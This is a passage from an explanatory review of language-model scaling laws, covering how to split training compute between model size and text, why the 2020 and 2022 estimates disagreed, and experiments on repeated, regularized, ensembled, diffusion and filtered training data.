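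Loss also depends on the type of network. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks of the 2016 work, at equal size and on the same text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did but were worse at predicting later ones, so the transformers reached a lower loss with the same corpus. Kaplan and colleagues also warned that improved regularization could change their results.

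A sweep also draws all its text from one source or mixture, so its exponents may not apply to text of a different kind or quality. In most sweeps since 2020, models have been trained on little or no text more than once. Training tokens and unique tokens therefore increase together, and the results cannot show whether another pass over the old text would have helped as much as new text.

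## Dividing a fixed training budget between size and text

With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a larger model only by using fewer tokens. The additive formula for loss implies that some balance between the two minimizes loss, but researchers have disagreed sharply about where it lies. In 2020 the leading advice was to use most additional compute to increase model size. Since 2022 it has been to increase model size and the amount of text at about the same rate.

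### Deriving the best split

Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is C/(6N). Substituting this into the additive formula leaves a loss that depends only on N:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B · (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term falls and the text term rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Making the model 1 percent larger lowers the size term by about α percent. It also uses up 1 percent of the tokens, which raises the text term by about β percent. At the best split the two changes cancel. Solving for N and D gives the form that Hoffmann and colleagues published:

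N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both powers of C are 1/2. With a hundred times as much compute, the best model then has ten times the parameters and trains on ten times the tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale. Lourie and colleagues point out that this ratio stays constant only when the exponents are equal. If β is larger, the text term shrinks faster as text is added, so model size should grow faster than the amount of text.

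A realistic budget is the 5.76 × 10^23 operations that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the best use of that compute is a model with about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The table compares this split with other ways of dividing the same budget.

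| Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Text term | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.33 | 296 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 1.994 |
| 36 | 2.67 | 74 | 0.103 | 0.059 | 1.979 |
| 72 | 1.33 | 18.5 | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |
| 144 | 0.67 | 4.6 | 0.063 | 0.099 | 1.979 |
| 280 | 0.34 | 1.2 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 |

(The last row has slightly more tokens than Gopher had, because 6ND leaves out some operations.)

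For a fixed training budget, loss changes little near the best model size. A model half or twice that size has a loss only 0.005 nats higher, so small errors in measured losses can shift the estimated best size a lot. A model of Gopher's size has a loss 0.019 nats, or about 1 percent, above the minimum. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, a well-divided budget could match that model's loss with little more than half the operations.

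### The advice of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a training compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. With ten times as much compute, the best model would be about 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times as much text. They advised training a very large model and stopping long before its loss levels off, because larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens.

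"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also notes that its results cannot all hold indefinitely. Its rule for avoiding overfitting requires text to grow as training compute to the power 0.54, about twice the exponent in its compute-optimal allocation. Following that allocation would therefore eventually lead to overfitting, even without repeating any text. The paper estimates that this conflict arises at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and predicts that its scaling laws will break down by then.

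The advice influenced the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and of several later models. GPT-3, Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, although the largest was three times the size of the smallest.

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, estimated the best split from their 400-odd training runs in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes, each for four different lengths of time, and looked up which model had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50 and the text as C^0.50.
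- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Loss plotted against size formed a valley, and its lowest point gave the best size for that budget. The exponents were 0.49 for size and 0.51 for text.
- They fitted the additive formula to all the final losses and derived the split from its constants, which gave 0.46 and 0.54.

The fixed-budget method gave similar results on two other collections, one of web text (0.50 and 0.50) and one of computer code (0.53 and 0.47).

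For Gopher's budget, the estimates of the best model size ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested these estimates by training a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of English text and code. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 percent correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent, and did better in 51 of the subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another benchmark, it averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4 percent and scored lower on only four.

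The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a somewhat different mixture of text. Its training text was also four times as large and so more likely to include some of the test passages, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to the question-answering results than to the loss. Two large runs can show that Gopher was too big for its budget, but not that 20 tokens per parameter is better than 10 or 40. That figure comes from the smaller runs, and the largest of the nine fixed budgets was nearly 200 times smaller than Gopher's.

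By the training-curve method, a compute-optimal model with 10 billion parameters needs about 205 billion tokens, and one with a trillion parameters needs 21 trillion, about 100 times as much text. Under the 2020 exponents, the same increase in size would have required only about 5.5 times as much.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training (warmup) and lower it towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, long enough for 131 billion tokens. A model evaluated after far fewer tokens had not yet benefited from the lower learning rate, so short training looked less effective than it was.

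In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little. They first reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time. The table shows their results on a corpus of web text. Each row keeps the earlier corrections, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate after warmup.

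| Training and counting method | Exponent for size | Predicted best size for Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 | 3 trillion |
| Output layer counted | 0.71 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 | 292 billion |
| Learning rate lowered to suit each run | 0.57 | 183 billion |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size | 0.50 | 77 billion |

The output layer turns the network's final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues did not count this layer's computation, which matters little for a large model but leaves out most of the computation in a very small one. The omission reduces a model's apparent size and compute by the same proportion, and this proportion is largest for small models. On a logarithmic plot of best size against compute, the points for small models therefore move down and to the left along a line of slope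 1, which makes the fitted curve steeper.

Warmup also distorted the results for small models. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, but the smallest models would have done best with less text than that in total, so they had to train longer than necessary to get past it. Small budgets therefore seemed to need a lot of text, and the amount needed seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup, in tokens, equal to the number of parameters.

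The last correction concerns the optimizer. In Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 experiments, each training step processed about half a million tokens, so the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. They knew this was a problem and adjusted for it afterwards, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. Porian and colleagues instead chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size. They tuned both at 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favoured that ratio, but their checks suggested that the effect was small.

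Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the gap to the omission of embeddings (the parameters for vocabulary and word positions) from the 2020 counts. They estimate that embeddings make up half of a model that has about 10 million other parameters. When they used the refitted 2022 formula to simulate models as small as those of 2020 and left embeddings out of the count, the exponent was 0.78. They then trained five tiny models, and the exponent was 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without. Barkeshli and colleagues later reproduced the gap in the same way with two-layer transformers.

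The two explanations differ on how much of the gap comes from which parameters were counted. Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues focused mainly on the unadjusted one. But both groups trace the error to the small models, where the omitted parameters, the warmup and the untuned settings all had their greatest effect. The 2020 recipe extrapolated the slope from those models to far larger ones.

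The additive formula in the 2022 work also favoured smaller models than the other two methods did. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that its published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. Correcting the fitting error raised the exponent for size from about 0.46 to 0.51 and brought the ratio back to about 20. They also objected to the interval of 0.454 to 0.455 that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported for the exponent, because an interval that narrow would have taken around 600,000 training runs to establish. The refit has a standard error of 0.018. An error of that size in the exponent changes the predicted number of tokens per parameter by about 28 percent for every thousandfold increase in compute.

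Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the parameter counts published in 2022 differ by up to 15.2 percent from those calculated from the published dimensions of the same models. The difference hardly matters, because the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stays near 20 with either set of counts.

They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the ratio of tokens to parameters but kept it constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters had a more serious effect, because it made the ratio rise or fall with compute. Subtracting enough parameters made larger budgets seem to need fewer tokens per parameter. Leaving out embeddings has a similar effect, so the test supports both the explanation of the 2020 result and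 the robustness of the 2022 result.

### How much the ratio varies

Other groups that repeated the analysis have mostly found that size and text should grow at similar rates, but not always at 20 tokens per parameter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for models trained on two web corpora, with no clear trend as compute increased. Meta's scaling study for Llama 3 pointed to about 40 at a budget of 4 × 10^25 operations. Text quality may explain some of the variation.

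The best ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on the network's design. A mixture-of-experts model has many sets of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token, so its compute depends on the active parameters, not the total. Experiments published in January 2025 suggest that the best number of tokens per active parameter is about three times that of an ordinary model when one parameter in eight is active, and about six times when one in thirty is. If the ordinary ratio is 40, the best ratios for these models would be about 120 and 240.

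The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the tokenizer, because a token can stand for more or less text. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 models that group bytes into segments inside the network, with average segment lengths from 1 to 12 bytes. At a budget of 10^20 operations, the best models had about 60 bytes of text per parameter, regardless of segment length. That is 60 tokens per parameter if each token is one byte, but only 13 at the 4.57 bytes per token of a common English tokenizer. They therefore recommend keeping the ratio of bytes to parameters the same when changing tokenizers. In their fit, this ratio falls by about 11 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, so it is close to constant over the range they tested, but the decline would add up over a much larger range.

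Even a ratio of bytes to parameters may not carry over to every design. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary transformers trained directly on bytes with models that used a standard tokenizer. At equal compute, the best byte models were smaller and had about 3.2 times as many bytes of text per parameter. Part of the difference may come from the training method, because the byte models processed four bytes at a time early in training and so covered about 1.9 times as much text for the same number of training tokens.

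A more serious doubt is whether the ratio holds for very large budgets. The outer exponent in the coupled formula of Videau and colleagues does not move the minimum, so the equations for the best split keep the same form, but the fitted constants differ. At the compute of the largest current models, the two formulas predict ratios that differ by a factor of 100, and the coupled formula follows the measured ratios more closely. Barkeshli and colleagues add preliminary evidence that the ratio may not stay constant when initial parameters and learning rates are set by a different method, designed to work across model sizes. A ratio of about 20 is therefore a reasonable guide for ordinary transformers near the scales of the 2022 runs, but a much weaker one for budgets thousands of times larger.

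### Training past the optimal ratio

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing loss at a fixed training budget. Most developers also have to pay for running the model afterwards. Generating or reading a token takes about 2N operations, so the cost of serving users grows with model size, while the number of tokens used in training makes no difference to it. If users send and receive T tokens over the model's lifetime, the total compute is

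6ND + 2NT

A smaller model trained on more text can match the loss of a larger one. It takes more compute to train but less to run. The table uses the refitted additive formula to compare three models with the same predicted loss, 1.974 nats per token. It gives compute in units of 10^23 operations.

| Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Total with 10 trillion tokens served | Total with 100 trillion tokens served |
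|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1.33 | 18.5 | 5.8 | 20 | 150 |
| 36 | 3.4 | 94 | 7.3 | 14.5 | 79 |
| 18 | 24 | 1,340 | 26 | 30 | 62 |

The largest model needs the least compute to train, but the 36-billion-parameter model needs the least overall if it processes 10 trillion tokens in use, and the 18-billion-parameter model needs the least if it processes 100 trillion. These figures are illustrative, since the additive formula is least accurate at extreme ratios and an operation may not cost the same in training and in use. Smaller models also need less memory and take less compute to fine-tune, as Hoffmann and colleagues noted in favour of Chinchilla.

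Sardana and Frankle added the expected cost of using the model to the 2022 analysis and, as Porian and colleagues summarize it, found that this shifts the best choice towards smaller models. Gadre and colleagues developed formulas that predict the loss and task performance of models trained past the compute-optimal point. By the additive formula, though, no amount of text would bring a model with fewer than about 10.6 billion parameters down to the loss in the table.

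A larger model can also make up for less text, which matters more for the claim that large models require large corpora. By the same formula, a model of Gopher's size could reach a loss of 1.974 with about 535 billion tokens instead of 1.33 trillion, using 60 percent less text but 56 percent more training compute. Even an infinitely large model would need about 186 billion tokens to reach that loss. A developer with plenty of compute and little text could therefore do well with far fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text.

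## Experiments with a fixed amount of text

Researchers can test whether a large corpus is necessary by holding the amount of unique text fixed and using more compute. They can make more passes over the corpus, train larger models, regularize them more strongly or use a different kind of network. In the experiments so far, extra compute has made up for only part of the missing text.

### Repeating the corpus

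In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of epochs. In their largest comparison, they trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters, one for a single pass over 178 billion tokens and the other for four passes over a quarter of that text. The second model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher.

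To describe such results, they kept the additive formula for loss but replaced the number of training tokens with an effective amount of text, D′, in which repeated tokens count for less than new ones:

D′ = U + U · r · (1 − e^(−(R−1)/r))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and r is a constant they estimated at about 15. After four epochs, D′ is 3.7U, so the repeated tokens are worth about 91 percent as much as new ones. After 16 epochs, D′ is 10.5U, and no number of epochs can raise it above 16U.

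Getting the most out of a small corpus took a lot of compute. For a single pass over 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal model has about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues reached less than half that model's loss by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, which took about 7,000 times the compute.

In the formula used by Muennighoff and colleagues, extra passes over the same text can stop helping but never increase the loss. In their experiments, however, loss eventually rose again when a model was too large or trained for too long. They left this effect out of the formula because they expected suitable regularization to prevent it.

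### Strong weight decay and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, with only 200 million tokens of web text but no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs or too many parameters raised the loss. Even with the best number of epochs and learning rate for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

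They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for the two largest. With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss, which closely followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. A large network therefore doesn't need a large corpus merely to avoid doing worse than a small one, which weakens the argument from overfitting behind the 2016 claim. But the extra size soon stops being useful. By this formula, the 1.4-billion-parameter model is already within 0.04 nats of an infinitely large one.

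Kim and colleagues also tested ensembles, averaging the outputs of several models trained on the same text with different random starting parameters and document orders. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. As they added members, the loss approached 3.34, or 3.27 when each member trained for more epochs with less weight decay, although those settings made the individual members worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that a single network learns only some of the useful patterns in its text, and that separately trained networks learn different ones.

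The table shows their estimates of the lowest loss each recipe can reach with 200 million tokens. The last column shows how much text the usual recipe would need to match that loss, as a multiple of 200 million tokens.

| Recipe | Lowest loss (nats per token) | Equivalent text |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
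| Ensemble with unlimited members of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The lower two rows are extrapolations from four model sizes and ensembles of up to five members, so the multiple of 5.17 is uncertain. The best ensemble actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, had the same effect as using 3.75 times as much text.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation because every member has to process every token. To reduce this, Kim and colleagues tried distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original corpus, with no additional human text. The distilled model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained directly, so it kept 83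 percent of the ensemble's gain at an eighth of the size. Distilling one 300-million-parameter model into a new one of the same size gave a loss of about 3.43.

### The cost of repetition

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured repetition more finely. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs, and compared each with a model of the same size that processed equally many tokens without repeats. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte, closely followed

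ΔL = 0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) · N/U

In z, N is the total number of parameters, including those for the vocabulary. Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling either the model's size or the number of extra epochs roughly doubles the added loss, and so does halving the corpus. For a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, training for four epochs adds only about 0.01 bits per byte, in line with what Muennighoff and colleagues had found, while sixteen epochs add about 0.3.

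Chai and Xiong also worked out how much new text would have brought the same benefit as the repeats. A token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102 percent of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about

2.7 · (D/N)^0.24 epochs

where N leaves out the vocabulary parameters. This comes to about 5 epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter and 10 at 300. Under the 2023 formula, the average value does not fall to half until about 25 epochs. Part of the difference probably arises because Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the runs that overfitted badly, while Chai and Xiong trained without any weight decay or dropout.

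On this account, a fixed corpus limits both the useful size of a model and the useful number of epochs. With 0.5 billion unique tokens, the predicted loss was lowest for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. With 1 billion, it was lowest for a model with 297 million parameters trained for 5.6 epochs. Within the range that Chai and Xiong tested, using more compute than this raised the predicted loss, however it was divided between parameters and epochs.

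The formula also helps explain why studies have disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. Larger models do tolerate less if the corpus stays the same. On 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15.3 for a model with 127 million parameters to 3.6 for one with 2 billion. When the web text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found a similar shift when they mixed 100 million tokens of medical text from PubMed with general web text. Of the seven repetition counts they first tried, 12 was best for a model with 200 million parameters and 8 for one with 520 million.

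The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that training on each part of the corpus several times in a row, instead of returning to it once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Repeating only a small part of a corpus can also harm the model. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) filled a tenth of the training budget with repeated documents and varied how often each one appeared. Intermediate numbers of repeats did the most damage. With around a hundred repeats, a model with 344 million parameters did no better than it would have with a third less compute and no repetition.

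### Whether a fixed corpus limits model size

Kim and colleagues found that a model with 1.4 billion parameters outperformed smaller ones when trained on 200 million tokens. Chai and Xiong found that 500 million tokens could support at most 164 million parameters. Regularization probably explains the difference, and Chai and Xiong note that their limit depends on the training recipe.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, varied weight decay directly. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and added an overfitting penalty to the additive formula. In its simplest form the penalty is P · (R − 1) · N/U, which is a constant times the z of Chai and Xiong. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 percent, from 0.023 to 0.007. For a model with 250 million parameters trained for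 eight epochs on 200 million tokens, that lowers the penalty from 0.20 to 0.06 nats. However, strong weight decay raised the loss at every compute budget when models made a single pass over fresh text, so it is worth using only when text is scarce relative to compute.

Lovelace and colleagues then used a more detailed version of their formula to choose the best model size and number of epochs for several budgets, and trained the models it recommended. These are the perplexities with 250 million unique tokens:

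| Training compute (operations) | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 23.4 (350 million parameters, 6 epochs) | 22.9 (350 million, 6 epochs) |
| 5 × 10^18 | 22.9 (700 million, 5 epochs) | 21.7 (550 million, 6 epochs) |
| 1 × 10^19 | 23.1 (3 billion, 2 epochs) | 20.3 (1 billion, 6 epochs) |

With the usual weight decay, the last doubling of compute made the model slightly worse, as one would expect near a ceiling, but perplexity kept falling when weight decay was strong. There were only a few runs, but they all came from one laboratory and used the same corpus and type of network, so they are better evidence than a comparison between the two conflicting studies.

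Regularization therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement, and the range of the experiments may explain some of the rest. Chai and Xiong mapped their ceiling with models trained on at least 5 tokens per parameter, while the largest model of Kim and colleagues processed only about 1.1 tokens per parameter. The two studies also disagree less than they appear to, because in both, adding parameters eventually stops helping unless the corpus grows too. As the model grows, the loss levels off under strong weight decay and rises without any.

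Muennighoff and colleagues had advised spending extra compute on smaller models trained for more epochs, but Lovelace and colleagues also found that, past a certain budget, larger models trained for fewer epochs do better. They traced the disagreement to the constants in the 2023 formula, which came from the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues and fitted the new single-epoch runs poorly. Refitting the constants to the new runs reversed the advice. In a direct test with 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for 3 epochs reached a perplexity of 17.7, while the model implied by the 2023 formula, with 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, reached 19.3. The bottom row of the table suggests that increasing model size eventually stops helping, since with ordinary weight decay the 3-billion-parameter model brought no improvement.

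Weight decay can be combined with other kinds of regularization. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next token both from the normal text and from a copy with some tokens hidden. With 100 million unique tokens and strong weight decay already in use, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text, which is a modest gain compared with the effect of weight decay itself.

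Xu and colleagues also compared strongly regularized models trained on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens. The gap in loss between the smallest and largest corpus widened as the models grew. Good regularization kept large models from doing worse than small ones on little text, but large models still benefited more from additional text. Videau and colleagues found the same kind of interaction between model size and amount of text, which the additive formula leaves out, in runs with plenty of text.

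### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model generates text by starting with every position hidden and filling the positions in over a series of steps. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model learns to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. The program hides different tokens in each epoch, so the model has a new prediction task each time a passage is repeated.

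Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary next-token models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. On the largest corpus, the best ordinary model had a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. According to their fitted formula, diffusion models benefited nearly as much from repeated text as from new text for up to about 100 epochs.

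Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, saw the same pattern in larger models. Ordinary models trained on 1 billion unique tokens repeated 96 times got worse as they grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters, while diffusion models got better. They also trained one model of each kind, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of mostly Python code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model scored higher on programming tests. They roughly estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much training compute as an ordinary one to reach its best performance. It also eventually overfits, though much later.

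These comparisons may have been unfair to ordinary models, because both groups used the standard weight decay of 0.1. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens. With the standard weight decay, the diffusion model again had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. A diffusion model's measured loss is only an upper limit on its true loss, so the two were about equal.

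Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a similar conclusion with models of about 0.6 billion parameters, trained for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. An ordinary model that predicted the next token from randomly masked text did almost as well as a diffusion model, which suggests that the masking is what helps. Simpler regularization did even more. These are the average accuracies on six language tests:

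| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.1 | 46.8% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Some evidence conflicts with this. Ni and colleagues also tried dropout and masking on ordinary models, and both helped but neither closed the gap. Prabhudesai and colleagues got no benefit from dropping attention weights, a form of dropout that Gao and colleagues also found did little for test scores. Neither Ni's group nor Prabhudesai's reported trying stronger weight decay. Most of the apparent advantage of diffusion on small corpora therefore seems to come from weak regularization in the models it was compared with. However, the comparisons that support this only go up to 664 million parameters, so diffusion could still have an advantage at the larger sizes Ni and colleagues tested.

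Ni and colleagues also found that when they trained an ordinary model for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens, its loss on held-out text began to rise partway through. On multiple-choice tests, however, the gap between the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers kept widening. An overfitted model can become overconfident, which raises its loss, and still get better at ranking answers. In all these experiments, therefore, a model's loss may stop improving before its abilities do.

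### Recursive transformers

A recursive transformer passes its input through the same block of layers many times, so it uses more compute per token with almost no extra parameters. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) tested this design in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, using corpora of 10 and 100 million words, roughly the range used in research on child-sized corpora.

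They first trained ordinary transformers with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The best size depended on both the test and the amount of text. As the models grew, grammar scores levelled off fairly early, but scores on COMPS, a test of knowledge about the properties of things, kept rising on the corpora of 50 and 100 million words.

With about 10 million words of text, a recursive model with 27.6 million parameters averaged 46.2 on three tests, against 45.1 for the best ordinary model. The recursive model's score rose as its block was repeated more times, up to 16, then fell slightly. With 100 million words, a recursive model with 404 million parameters had a better average than an ordinary one with 1.22 billion, though it used much more compute. The gains are modest, but they show that a network's design also affects how much it can learn from a given text, as the comparisons of image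 networks had suggested.

### How far compute can replace text

The best measured result comes from an ensemble by Kim and colleagues, which made 200 million tokens as useful as about 750 million. If each of its five members made 16 passes over the text, as their tuning rule implies, training took about 1.3 × 10^20 operations. That is about 11,000 times as many as a single pass with a 10-million-parameter model, the size suggested by a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

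Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a power law in the amount of text to each of three training recipes. All three curves had exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and levelled off at a loss between 1.89 and 1.96. With 200 million tokens, their best recipe reaches only 3.17, however much compute goes into larger models and ensembles. By these fits, closing the remaining gap of more than 1.2 nats would take more text or a method not tried in these experiments. The similar exponents also imply that better training reduces the text needed by a roughly constant share at every scale. Halving the reducible loss would still take 18 to 20 times as much text under any of the three recipes.

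It is unknown whether that constant share holds for commercial models, because most of these experiments used at most a few billion unique tokens and current models train on trillions. In one larger case, Kim and colleagues continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. Ensembling may not explain the whole difference, because the model with more text used the original training settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes had already raised the score of a single model on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent. Meta had also pretrained the Llama model on a large general corpus, so the result is weak evidence about learning a language from scratch.

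If a fivefold reduction in training data did hold at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, the model could be trained on about 3 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. That would still be roughly 4,000 times the size of the corpus that Jozefowicz and colleagues used in 2016.

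## Experiments with better text instead of more

The best recipe for a fixed corpus made 200 million tokens about as useful as 750 million without changing the text. Developers can also improve the text by removing pages that a model learns little from, or by having another model write new ones. If a small, well-chosen corpus can train a large model as well as a large corpus can, then the model needs information, which usually but not necessarily comes from a large volume of text.

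### Cleaning web text

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes spam, menus and many copies of the same page. Filtering removes documents that fail a test, such as being in English or getting a high score from a program trained to recognize good writing. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. Developers often discard almost all of the text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that one heavily cleaned corpus keeps about 1 percent of the archive, which still leaves 3.8 trillion tokens.

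Removing text can make a corpus more useful. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports a 61-word sentence that occurred over 60,000 times in C4, a popular web corpus. Models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorized passages a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better.

Such improvements are hard to measure by loss on a fixed test set, because when the corpus changes, the loss depends on how closely the training text resembles the test text as well as on how much the model has learned. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on ordinary C4 and on a version with more duplicates removed, and tested both on ordinary C4. The deduplicated text gave a higher loss, but this doesn't show that it made a worse model, because the test set still contained the kind of text they had removed.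 Testing each model on its own corpus is no better, since repetitive text is easier to predict. Researchers therefore use several outside collections of text, or tests of ability, though these have their own biases.

### Corpora and training methods from 2019 to 2025

An experiment published in September 2026 compared the benefits of better text and better training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one public corpus and one open model recipe, meaning a network design with its training settings. They trained models with different combinations of corpus and recipe, using up to 10^19 operations, and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while updating the recipe over the same period cut it by a factor of 3.7.

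The 2019 corpus held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 corpus was far larger, and its developers had selected the text with a program trained to predict which text would improve a model. The size of the corpus probably explains little of the gain, because at 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations are enough to train on only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the 2019 corpus contained.

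When the experimenters changed corpus and recipe together, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, so the two factors should not be multiplied to give 44.

The largest runs used less than one three-millionth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and some network improvements help only at large scale. The benchmarks were also fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile, which includes patents, court opinions and code, did worse than the 2019 corpus, probably because little of that material helps with such questions. The result is good evidence that content matters for small models, but the factor of 12 may not hold for large ones, which have more capacity to spare for poor text.

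### How cleaning changes the scaling law

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 versions of a web corpus by filtering, deduplicating or rewriting it. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on these versions, and fitted the additive formula for loss to the results for each version. To reduce the problem of the fixed test set, they measured loss on many kinds of English text.

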